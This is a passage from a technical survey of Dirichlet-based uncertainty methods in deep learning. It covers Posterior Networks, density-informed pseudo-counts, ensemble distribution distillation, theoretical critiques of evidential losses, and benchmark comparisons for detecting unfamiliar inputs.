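Smoother functions for turning logits into evidence help, since their gradient fades gradually and doesn't vanish at once. Pandey and colleagues use the exponential for negative logits and a straight line for positive ones. They also add a term to the loss when the logit z_y of the correct class is negative:

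$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cor}} = -\frac{K}{\alpha_0}\, z_y$$

The term's weight is the vacuity K/α₀, held constant when computing gradients. With zero evidence the weight is 1, so the term raises the correct logit at full strength, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. This restores learning on hard examples, but the term is again a sum over the training set, so it doesn't directly train the output for the tractor.

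### Counting the training data nearby

Instead of letting the network output any amount of evidence, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tie the evidence to an estimate of how many training examples lie near the input. An encoder network first maps the input x to a short vector of features z. For each class, a normalizing flow then estimates the density of the training examples at z. A flow warps a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through a series of invertible steps, which allows an exact calculation of the resulting density. The Dirichlet parameters are

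$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\; p(z \mid c)$$

where N_c is the number of training examples of class c. The density of each class integrates to one, so the total evidence for a class over the whole feature space is N_c, which Charpentier and colleagues call a "certainty budget". Raising the evidence near the cats therefore lowers it elsewhere, without a single tractor in the training set.

Suppose the formula works perfectly, and the training photographs that resemble the blurred animal have evenly divided labels. The Dirichlet then depends on how many there are:

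| Similar training photographs | α | Standard deviation of the cat probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.236 | 0.265 |
| 99 | (34, 34, 34) | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 990 | (331, 331, 331) | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The mean is one third for each class in every row, but the spread shrinks as data accumulate. A Prior Network trained with reverse KL would output (34, 34, 34) for both 99 and 990 photographs, because its precision comes from the target strength ν. Counting also gives (1, 1, 6) for the clear fox with five training examples.

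In practice the counts are less literal, because N_c p(z | c) is a number of examples per unit of volume and so depends on the scale of the features. If the encoder doubled the scale of each of six features, the density would fall by a factor of 64, and 99 observations would become 1.5 with no change to the photographs. The encoder learns its features together with the density, and the loss favours high evidence for correct labels, so training tends to pack the familiar examples tightly.

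Charpentier and colleagues tested each component on Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example, and held out two classes as unfamiliar inputs. They measured how well each version detected these inputs by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The full method scored 88.7, and a version without the density scored 31.2. That version also classified only 55% of the familiar examples correctly, compared with 98% for the full method, so the gap in detection scores doesn't isolate the density's effect on uncertainty. Training the encoder first and then fitting the density kept the accuracy at 98% but lowered the detection score to 71.8.

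Another test gave CIFAR-10 networks images with pixel values from 0 to 255, although the training images ranged from 0 to 1. A Posterior Network scored 100 at detecting these images. A reverse KL Prior Network, trained with random noise as its unfamiliar inputs, scored 17.8 because its precision was higher far from the training data.

Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced the separate densities with a single one and let a linear layer predict the class probabilities. They proved that the evidence falls to zero as one multiplies almost any input by ever larger numbers. The proof assumes a density with bounded derivatives and a ReLU encoder that does not flatten any direction of its feature space.

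The theorem rules out runaway evidence, but a photograph of a tractor is not an extreme input, since its pixels lie in the same range as those of the animal photographs. Its evidence depends on where the encoder maps it, and the encoder learned only features that help to separate cats, dogs and foxes. If the tractor shares those features with a fox, the encoder maps it near the foxes and the network gives it similar evidence.

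### Why not measure the density of the image itself?

Skipping the encoder would avoid that problem, but density estimation becomes unreliable in high dimensions, partly because the data become sparse. Dividing each of six features into ten intervals already gives a million cells, far more than the number of training images in the usual datasets, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 features.

In high dimensions, the points of highest density can also be atypical. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but almost every draw lies about 55 units away, since the squared distance averages 3,072. The density at the origin is about e^1,536 times that of a typical draw. A formula that turns density into evidence would therefore assign the most evidence to a uniformly grey image at the origin, although the distribution practically never produces one. Charpentier and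 colleagues cite a similar result for Glow, a flow trained directly on pixels, whose density could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers.

A short feature vector is a compromise. In experiments, performance fell when the vector was too long, but a short one may discard the information that makes an input unfamiliar.

### Separating the class from the density

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, arrive at a similar formula by asking what should determine the precision. They prove that under a common form of the evidential loss, the precision on familiar inputs depends on a constant in the loss and not on the amount of data. One existing variant, R-EDL, tunes such a constant on held-out data. Tuning it to detect unfamiliar inputs requires examples of them.

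Their replacement uses two models, trained separately. A classifier estimates the label probabilities π̂(x), and a density estimator estimates p̂(x), the density of inputs regardless of class. With n training examples,

$$\alpha = 1 + n\;\hat p(x)\;\hat\pi(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, n p(x) P(c | x) and N_c p(x | c) are equal, so with perfect estimates and the same features, this method and Posterior Network would output the same Dirichlet. When the estimates are wrong, an error in one class's density can change the class that Posterior Network predicts, but in this method it changes only the precision. This method can also use any classifier, including a random forest. *Natural Posterior Network* had already separated the class prediction from the precision, though it still trained them together, and Carlotti and colleagues compare their method only with the original Posterior Network.

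They prove that if both estimates converge to their true values, the Dirichlet concentrates on the true label probabilities as n grows. In the example, 990 photographs would correctly give a sharper peak than 99.

On CIFAR-10, the full method classified 95.0% of the images correctly and detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.9. Removing the density left accuracy unchanged but lowered the AUROC to 50, which is chance level. Removing the classifier lowered accuracy to 10%, also chance level, but left the AUROC at 96.9. The detection score therefore comes entirely from the density, so someone who only wants to detect unfamiliar images could threshold the density and would not need a Dirichlet.

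The experiments also depart from the idea of a count. On CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues fit one Gaussian per class to 640 features of the finished classifier. Log densities in that many dimensions can be so negative that their exponentials round to zero on a computer. To avoid this, Carlotti and colleagues subtract the average log density of the training images and divide by the standard deviation before taking the exponential. An image with an average log density then gets a "density" of exp(0) = 1 and a count of n, which is 40,000. An image whose log density is six standard deviations below the average gets a count of 99.

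This probably explains why the network often remained confident in one of its ten classes on CIFAR-100 images. The density was not low enough to offset the classifier. When all the counts were multiplied by factors between 0.1 and 10, the AUROC did not change, but the average squared distance from a uniform prediction on CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.21 to 0.42. So the method can rank inputs well, but its precision can't be read as a number of observations.

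A test on spectra from the LAMOST telescope was harder. The networks learned to distinguish galaxies from quasars, and stars served as the unfamiliar class. The method matched the 89.3% accuracy of a five-network ensemble, but its AUROC for detecting stars was only 67.9, compared with 74.3 for the ensemble. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small training set and to features that stars share with the other two classes. Their method did much better than Posterior Network on all three datasets, but the underlying networks differed, so the margins can't be attributed to the formula alone.

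### Copying an ensemble into one network

The spread of an ensemble's outputs can indicate unfamiliarity without any special training data, but every member must run on each input. Ordinary distillation trains a single "student" network to reproduce the ensemble's average output, which loses the spread. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, train the student to output a Dirichlet that fits the whole cloud:

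1. Train M networks from different random starting points.
2. Run each of them on every training input and store the outputs π⁽¹⁾ to π⁽ᴹ⁾.
3. Train the student to give these outputs a high density, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(\pi^{(m)} \mid \alpha\big)$$

This is a form of the forward KL loss, which suits the student because the stored outputs are samples from the distribution it should learn. Early in training, though, most of the outputs are in the corners of the simplex, while the student's Dirichlet is near the centre. Malinin and colleagues therefore soften both by dividing the logits by a temperature, which they gradually lower to 1.

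Each ensemble had 100 networks, so the student reduces the computation per prediction by a factor of about 100, although the developer still has to train the whole ensemble first. The table gives the error rate and the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The detection score is mutual information, except in the first two rows, where only entropy is available.

| | Errors | AUROC against LSUN | AUROC against TinyImageNet |
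|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4 | 75.6 | 70.5 |
| Student of the average | 28.0 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Student of the distribution | 27.9 | 83.8 | 77.2 |
| The same, with extra inputs | 28.0 | 86.5 | 80.5 |
| Ensemble | 26.3 | 88.4 | 81.7 |

The student recovers much of the ensemble's advantage, and the comparison with the student of the average shows that the spread matters for detection. The last improvement came from extra inputs, in this case CIFAR-10 images. On artificial data with three spiral-shaped classes, a student trained only on familiar points had patches of low mutual information far from the data. Adding a ring of distant points, with the ensemble's outputs as their targets, removed the patches. As with a Prior Network, the developer has to find extra inputs, but the student doesn't need them to be labelled or marked as familiar or unfamiliar.

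### What the single Dirichlet loses

A Dirichlet can't reproduce every cloud of ensemble outputs. For the three networks that each gave 0.98 to a different class for the tractor, the Dirichlet with the highest likelihood has parameters of about (0.26, 0.26, 0.26). Its expected data uncertainty is 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the three networks, and its mutual information is 0.62 instead of 0.99. Malinin and colleagues saw a similar distortion on real images. The student's uncertainty matched the ensemble's on familiar inputs but was consistently higher on unfamiliar ones. The student still ranked the inputs by uncertainty in the same order, so detection did not suffer.

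The likelihood depends heavily on the logarithms of the smallest probabilities, which becomes a serious problem with many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, found that this loss makes the student focus on the spread of probabilities among the least likely classes. They instead summarize the ensemble with a "proxy" Dirichlet and train the student to match it using reverse KL divergence. This worked on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and on a translation task with 40,000.

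Another drawback appeared in language tasks. *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) reports that a student trained to match the ensemble's distribution of predictions did not perform well on its own. Good results required running two networks, one trained on the ensemble's average prediction to supply the corrections and another trained on the distribution to supply the uncertainty.

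*A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) extends this approach beyond classification by training the student to predict a distribution over whatever quantities the ensemble outputs. A single network can also serve as its own ensemble if it uses dropout. In 2022, Fathullah and Gales proposed a version that trains a network on its own outputs under random Gaussian noise, which avoids training many separate networks.

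In a bootstrap version, each member has its own random starting point and its own training set, which is the same size as the original and drawn from it at random with replacement. The student then learns from the members' outputs as before. If the original set contains five foxes, a resampled set contains five on average, but about one member in eight gets two or fewer. Those members will often misjudge a clear fox, so the cloud spreads out where the data are thin. The spread therefore reflects the limits of the training set more directly than when only the starting points differ. The members may still agree about tractors, because no resampled set contains one either.

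Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, leave out the student and fit a Dirichlet to the ensemble's outputs separately for each input. They match the mean and variance of each class probability, with an optional likelihood step afterwards. Solving the variance formula for the precision gives

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{m_c(1-m_c)}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_c)} - 1$$

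For the tractor, each class has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 0.209 across the three networks, so α₀ is 0.06 and each parameter is 0.02. The expected data uncertainty of this Dirichlet is 0.06, which is much closer to the ensemble's 0.11 than maximum likelihood's 0.48 is. The fit is closer because the variance hardly depends on how small the smallest probabilities are.

They used an ensemble because evidential training is fragile. In one of their examples, with many classes and few data, an evidential network with the wrong penalty schedule inflated the evidence for all classes equally, and its accuracy fell to chance. The members of their ensemble are ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which avoids such failures. They report that withholding the predictions with the highest Dirichlet variance worked as well as or better than doing the same with evidential networks. However,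 every member must run on every input, and distillation removes that extra computation.

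## Does the spread of a learned Dirichlet measure what the model does not know?

Uncertainty from lack of knowledge should shrink towards zero on familiar inputs as the training set grows. Data uncertainty is a property of the labels, so it should not change with a setting that the developer picks. These requirements follow from the definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty, but Prior Networks and most evidential networks meet neither. Better optimisation would not help, because the loss function itself causes both failures.

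### The best possible output

Reverse KL training has its lowest loss when the parameter for each class is one plus ν times the true probability of that class. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that the same target governs a much wider family of methods. Many evidential losses combine the expected logarithmic loss with a penalty of weight λ for departing from the flat Dirichlet. That combination is reverse KL in disguise:

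$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\ln \pi_y] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1+\nu e_y)\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The two sides agree because the log density of the corner target differs from that of the flat Dirichlet only by ν ln π_y and a constant. Posterior Network, Natural Posterior Network and belief matching (a method with a loss derived from variational inference) therefore all share one optimum with the Prior Network:

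$$\alpha_c = 1 + \nu\, P(y=c \mid x)$$

The parameters of the learned Dirichlet do not depend on the size of the training set. With ν = 99, the blurred animal gets (34, 34, 34) whether the network was trained on a thousand such photographs or a million.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and a perfect optimiser. Finite data do not rescue the method, because the loss is an average over examples. For photographs that the network cannot tell apart, only the proportions of the labels matter, so one "cat" in three has the same effect as a thousand in three thousand. Carlotti and colleagues work out the opposite extreme, a network that memorises every training label. It gives each training example exactly ν units of evidence for its own label, so a clear fox from a class with five examples gets (1, 1, 100), where counting gives (1, 1, 6). In both extremes the vacuity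 is

$$u = \frac{K}{K+\nu}$$

for every familiar input. With three classes and ν = 99, that is 0.029, for rare foxes and common cats alike.

Shen and colleagues analyse a version of Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss that applies the penalty to the whole Dirichlet, and find that it too has a fixed target, though one without a simple formula. The original loss penalises only evidence for the wrong classes. For a photograph that is always labelled "cat", it therefore keeps falling as the evidence for "cat" grows without limit, even if there is only one such photograph.

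The developer's setting also changes the reported data uncertainty. Take a photograph whose true label probabilities are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.112. The formula gives these best outputs:

| λ | ν | Best α | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | (10.8, 1.1, 1.1) | 0.506 | 0.066 | 0.231 |
| 0.01 | 100 | (99, 2, 2) | 0.182 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
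| 0.001 | 1,000 | (981, 11, 11) | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | (9801, 101, 101) | 0.113 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

A small λ brings the estimated data uncertainty close to the true value, but only by making the Dirichlet so narrow that it expresses near-certainty about the label probabilities, regardless of the amount of training data.

### What trained networks do

Shen and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial points in the plane and on real data. They trained networks on samples of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out inputs from the training distribution. Test accuracy rose with sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. When they varied λ, the estimated data uncertainty varied with it.

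The experiments focused on four methods with this loss: the reverse KL Prior Network, belief matching, Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network. The results for the last two are surprising, because their density-based counts should grow with the data. But the loss favours the same total evidence ν at every familiar input, and an encoder can produce that total for any sample size by rescaling its features. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it.

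### Why more examples do not add up

Carlotti and colleagues explain the constant precision by writing down the statistical model that evidential training implicitly fits. It works as follows.

1. Every training photograph has its own list of label probabilities, drawn independently from the flat Dirichlet.
2. The photograph's single label is drawn from that list. The label "cat" turns (1, 1, 1) into (2, 1, 1).
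3. The model counts that one label as ν labels, which gives (1 + ν, 1, 1). With ν = 99, this is the familiar corner target (100, 1, 1).
4. A single network approximates all of these posteriors at once, working only from the images.

Statisticians call the last step amortised variational inference, meaning that one network produces the approximate posterior for every example. They call step 3 tempering.

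In this model, each of a million smudges has its own unknown class probabilities, unrelated to the others, and only one label. Under exact Bayesian inference, these labels would not change the prediction for the next smudge, and a photograph of a cat would still get a probability of one third for each class. All the learning comes from step 4, where the network has to give similar images similar outputs. It does this by averaging their targets, and the average of a million targets with precision 102 still has precision 102. In the usual model of a tossed coin, by contrast, all the tosses share one unknown probability, so their counts add up.

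This diagnosis is the reason that Carlotti and colleagues replace the constant ν with a density-based count.

### Can a different loss do better?

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether losses of this kind encourage a network to report its uncertainty faithfully. They reduced the problem to coin tosses, where a learner sees N tosses and reports a distribution over the probability of heads. They require that the distribution's uncertainty, averaged over possible sequences of tosses, never rises as N grows and falls at some point. They also require that the distribution converges to a spike at the true probability.

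Without a penalty, the loss is an ordinary loss averaged over draws from the predicted distribution. If the ordinary loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that a spread-out distribution never has a lower loss than one concentrated entirely at its mean. After three heads in ten tosses, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on 0.3, and the same is true after 3,000 heads in 10,000. The best distribution therefore has no spread, even when the model has seen little data.

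Bengs and colleagues claimed that when the loss includes an entropy penalty with weight λ, a large λ prevents convergence to the truth and a small λ again produces a spike. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which take the differential entropy of a spike to be 0 when it is −∞. With the correct value, a spike incurs an infinite penalty, so it is never the best report for positive λ, and the claim about small λ fails. The claim about large λ extends to every positive λ.

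The corrected learner still breaks the requirement that uncertainty falls as labels accumulate. With ν = 99, its best output after one blurred animal labelled "cat" is (100, 1, 1). After many evenly divided labels, its best output is (34, 34, 34), which has higher mutual information and differential entropy.

The 2022 paper also simulates a fair coin. It computes the best report under a squared-error loss and gives its entropy in bits, on a scale where a uniform report scores about 10 and a spike scores 0. With λ = 1, the entropy was 9.6 after 10 tosses, 8.2 after 100, 6.4 after 1,000 and 3.2 after 100,000. Bengs and colleagues stress that 3.2 is still far from zero, but every tenfold increase in the data lowered the entropy by about 1.7 bits. The spread therefore shrank by a factor of roughly the square root of ten each time, which is the normal rate for statistical estimates. A penalty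 applied to every toss would prevent this shrinkage.

The values match a standard deviation of √(λ/2N) almost exactly when there are at least 100 tosses and λ is at least 0.1. Minimising the total squared error plus one penalty for the whole dataset gives this result, so the simulation appears to have applied the penalty only once. If so, it supports the paper's explanation that the influence of the prior never fades because there is one prior per training example.

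A developer could imitate the correct behaviour by lowering λ as the training set grows. Bengs and colleagues object that the developer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. A single λ for the whole dataset would also treat foxes, which have five examples, the same as cats, which have thousands.

### Why single labels cannot reward honesty

The 2022 paper examined particular losses, which left open whether somebody might invent a better one. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, set out to close that gap. For ordinary predictions, a loss is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe in. The paper extends the idea to second-order distributions. If a learner believes Q but reports R, its expected loss is

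$$S(R, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[L(R,y)\big] = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_Q[\pi_c]\; L(R,c)$$

The right-hand side depends on the belief Q only through its mean. A learner whose belief is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) and one whose belief is Dirichlet(34, 34, 34) both have mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so any given report has the same expected loss for both. If accurate reporting minimizes the expected loss for each learner, the two reports must have equal expected loss. Otherwise, one learner would do better by giving the other's report. The loss therefore cannot reward both learners for reporting their spread accurately.

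The paper's theorem is stated differently, and part of it is too strong. Under the theorem, a loss cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is that the loss falls exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher mean probability. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets this condition and is proper. But this loss does not depend on the spread, so the counterexample does not contradict the paper's main conclusion that no loss encourages a faithful report.

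Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the prediction and the training data. A second-order prediction is a distribution over label probabilities, but the loss compares it with only a label. A fairer comparison would need a sample of label probabilities for the same input, which doesn't exist because the true probabilities for a given input are fixed. They conclude that second-order learning has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences how much uncertainty the model ends up with.

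### A comparison with retrained networks

If no true second-order distribution exists, we need another standard to measure a network against. As a practical standard, Jürgens and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier many times, each time on a fresh training set of size N from the same source, and recording its prediction for a given input. The distribution of these predictions, which they call the reference distribution, shows how much the prediction might have varied with other training data. They don't treat it as the one correct answer, since it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

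The theory of Jürgens and colleagues covers regression and counts as well as classification. When the loss depends only on the mean prediction, many Dirichlets are equally good and the spread is arbitrary, as it is with softmax. When the loss averages over the second-order distribution without a penalty, the optimal distribution is concentrated at a single point. Adding the penalty is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over all training examples at a level set by λ, which they call an "uncertainty budget". Their theorem only shows that some choices of λ and input lead to a mismatch with the reference distribution, so it does not by itself rule out a λ that happens to avoid one. The formula of Shen and colleagues is a stronger objection, because it gives all familiar inputs the same precision, while the reference distribution is normally wider where data are scarce.

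To see the effect in practice, they generated very noisy labels for a two-class problem with a single input x between 0 and 0.5. The probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. They built the reference distribution by training small networks on 100 resampled datasets, for N = 100, 500 and 1,000. They then compared it with networks of the same size that output a Beta distribution, using inputs from 0 to 1, half of them outside the training range.

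Without a penalty, the averaged loss produced very narrow bands around the mean. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no data. The formula of Shen and colleagues predicts that, with this penalty, the best output for a familiar input whose true probability is 0.5 is a Beta(51, 51) distribution, whose 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60 at all three sample sizes.

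They also measured the average distance between the two distributions for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and the two were not close at any of these values. In a further experiment, they trained 40 networks from different random starting points on the same 1,000 examples. With the averaged loss and no penalty, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the optimum is a spike. With the loss on the mean, the parameters varied widely between runs, so the reported uncertainty depended largely on the starting point.

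### What remains useful for ranking

The most common defence of these methods is that the spread of the Dirichlet can still rank inputs by the model's uncertainty, even if its magnitude is not meaningful. Jürgens and colleagues themselves suggest that this ranking is why evidential networks often detect unfamiliar inputs well.

Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with an existing kind of detector, which assigns each input an "energy" equal to minus the logarithm of the summed exponentiated logits. Training this detector lowers the energy of familiar inputs and raises that of unfamiliar ones. If the exponentiated logits are the Dirichlet parameters, their sum is the precision α₀, so both methods train the same quantity in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, the average detection score improved every time they reduced λ, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, so the best setting had a target precision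 of about 10,000. If this precision were a count of labels, the training set of 40,000 photographs would have to contain about 10,000 labels for photographs just like each one.

They also replaced the reverse KL loss with one that has no basis in Dirichlet theory, the squared distance between the logarithms of the outputs and of the corner target. On artificial data, the uncertainty maps looked much the same with either loss. The results depended instead on whether a method used unfamiliar training examples or a density estimate. Belief matching, which uses neither, could not separate the familiar region from the rest.

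The appeal to ranking does not refute any of the critiques, but it makes them irrelevant to a user who only wants to flag unfamiliar inputs. It does not extend to rankings among familiar inputs. A hospital that wants to know which diseases need more labelled scans would look for classes with few examples, but at the optimum vacuity cannot identify them, because it is K/(K + ν) for every class. A trained network may fall short of the optimum in ways that correlate with scarcity, but nothing in the loss makes it do so.

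Some researchers use these methods as a heuristic despite the critiques. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) predict the probability of a click on a search result by multiplying the probability that the user looks at its position by the probability that the item there is attractive. Their network outputs a Beta distribution for each probability. They show that their training objective is highest when every Beta distribution collapses to a single point, and accept that the critiques apply to their method in theory. They keep it anyway, citing Meinert and colleagues' argument that evidential learning gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, not an exact measurement. Their experiments indicate that the network captures uncertainty on unseen data. If so, the result depends partly on training that stops short of the optimum, which is uncomfortable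 to rely on.

### Learning the spread from many networks

A stronger reply is to change what the network learns from. Shen and colleagues trace the failures to Malinin and Gales's decision in 2018 to drop model uncertainty. With only one network, the Dirichlet's spread has nothing to describe, so the developer has to invent a target for it. Training many networks provides a target, the measured spread of their predictions, which a single Dirichlet network can then learn by distillation.

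Their bootstrap version distils 100 ordinary classifiers, each trained on a random 80% of the training images, into a Dirichlet network. In their experiments, the network's mutual information did fall as the training set grew.

This answers the objection about sample size, since more data make the classifiers agree. It also avoids the 2023 impossibility argument, which applies when training has no sample of label probabilities, because the classifiers' outputs are such a sample. Shen and colleagues also claim that the argument has little bearing on ordinary evidential training, since this uses a KL divergence to a target distribution. That seems wrong, because the target in ordinary training depends only on the label, so the loss is still a function of the reported distribution and one label.

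The method was inspired by the work of Jürgens and colleagues and comes close to their reference distribution without matching it. Subsets that each contain 80% of the images overlap heavily, so the standard deviation of a simple label frequency across subsets is half what it would be across fresh datasets. With 990 evenly ambiguous photographs, the cat frequency would vary by 0.0075 between subsets, compared with 0.015 between fresh datasets. The spread shrinks at the right rate as the dataset grows but is too small, although differences in random starting points will add some spread.

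Shen and colleagues have not proved that the spread vanishes for large networks and leave the proof to future work. Resampling the animals also does not make the classifiers disagree about tractors.

### Testing the spread with epistemic calibration

The remaining reply is that one could check the reported uncertainty against data. *Can we trust our models?* defines a test for two-class problems called epistemic calibration. Among all inputs for which the network reports the same second-order distribution, the share of positive labels, r, should equal the mean of that distribution. The paper proves that this is equivalent to requiring the variance of the distribution to equal the expected squared difference between r and a probability φ drawn from it.

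Epistemic calibration is a stricter test than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs only by their mean prediction. Suppose a network's mean prediction is 0.7 for each of 300 photographs, and 70% of them are positive. If the 100 photographs with a wide predicted distribution are positive 50% of the time and the other 200 are positive 80% of the time, the network is calibrated in the ordinary sense but not epistemically.

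However, the test says little about the size of the spread. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[(r-\varphi)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\varphi) + \big(r-\mathbb{E}[\varphi]\big)^2$$

Setting this equal to the variance cancels the variance on both sides, so the test requires only that the mean is right. For inputs that are positive half the time, a network passes whether it reports a uniform distribution or a Beta distribution with parameters (1000, 1000). An evidential network at its optimum would therefore pass on such inputs for any ν. This fits the argument from 2023, since the test uses one label per input, which gives information only about the mean.

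Epistemic calibration thus partly answers the objection that second-order predictions can't be checked against data, and it can reveal inputs where a wide spread goes with a biased mean. It doesn't address the dependence on λ or the uncertainty that stays constant as data grow. Retraining on samples of different sizes, as Shen and colleagues did, is a more informative test of those two problems.

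The paper split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no problems each and compared Bayesian methods, ensembles and some simpler techniques. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of random units, were among the best calibrated. Random forests did worst among the methods whose variance the test is meant for. The paper did not test a network trained to output a Dirichlet.

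## How well do Dirichlet models detect unfamiliar inputs in tests?

A constant in the loss sets the spread of an evidential network's Dirichlet, so the spread can't measure how much the network has left to learn. It may still rank inputs usefully, and the standard tests measure only the ranking.

### The two tests

In a test of out-of-distribution detection, researchers train a classifier on one collection of images, then mix test images from that collection with images from another. Each image gets an uncertainty score, usually mutual information or differential entropy. The AUROC is the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in which the unfamiliar image has the higher score.

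Suppose four animal photographs score 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and three vehicle photographs score 0.04, 0.15 and 0.30. The vehicles score higher than two, three and four of the animals respectively. That is nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the AUROC.

A detector with an AUROC of 95 can still flag many familiar images once a system sets a threshold. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images also flags 25% of the familiar ones at an AUROC of 95, and 68% at an AUROC of 80.

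Selective classification, also called selective prediction, tests uncertainty scores on familiar images only. The classifier may withhold its most uncertain predictions, so a good score ranks wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones. Some researchers report an AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Others withhold predictions for a growing share of the images, record the accuracy on the rest, and average over all shares. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, withholding a tenth of the predictions raises accuracy to 100% with a perfect score and leaves it at 90% with a random one.

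Selective classification tests normally use total uncertainty or the maximum probability, because ambiguity and ignorance can both cause mistakes. Neither score uses the precision α₀, so a good result is little evidence that the Dirichlet has the right shape.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki use the total variance of the Dirichlet instead, which does depend on α₀. They sort a held-out set by variance, pick the threshold at which about 10% of the retained predictions are wrong, and apply that threshold to new images. To see how stable the ranking is, they trained 50 ordinary classifiers on a medical dataset from different random starting points and derived a variance from each one's softmax outputs. At the same 10% error rate, the share of images a classifier could keep ranged from 56% to 69%. Gaps of a few points between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better if each was trained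 only once.

### Older evidential methods against distilled ensembles

Shen and colleagues compared nine Dirichlet methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same base networks for every method and averaging each score over five runs. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes), along with the original test images after blurring, pixel shuffling or contrast changes. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with mutual information as the score. Fisher-EDL is a variant of Sensoy and colleagues' evidential loss that weights errors by Fisher information, a measure of how sharply a distribution changes with its parameters.

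| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Original evidential loss | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Fisher-EDL | 91.3 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
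| Student of a dropout network | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Student of an ensemble | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Student of a bootstrap ensemble | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Belief matching beat the Prior Network by 13 to 25 points and the Natural Posterior Network by far more, although it uses neither a density estimate nor unfamiliar training images. The Natural Posterior Network mostly ranked familiar and unfamiliar inputs the wrong way round by mutual information, and differential entropy raised its scores only to between 55 and 70. Shen and colleagues conclude that the older methods perform comparably whatever extras of this kind they use, but these results are less favorable to the extras.

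They also conclude that distilled ensembles do better, and the difference is clearer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the student of the bootstrap ensemble averaged 94.9 over the four unfamiliar datasets, and belief matching averaged 94.3. On CIFAR-100, the student of the ordinary ensemble averaged 75.7, while five of the six older methods scored between 66.9 and 70.6 and the Natural Posterior Network scored 48.7. With differential entropy, the ordinary ensemble's student averaged 80.9, and no older method exceeded 70.4. Distillation alone does not produce this lead, because the student of a dropout network did worse than most of the older methods on CIFAR-100.

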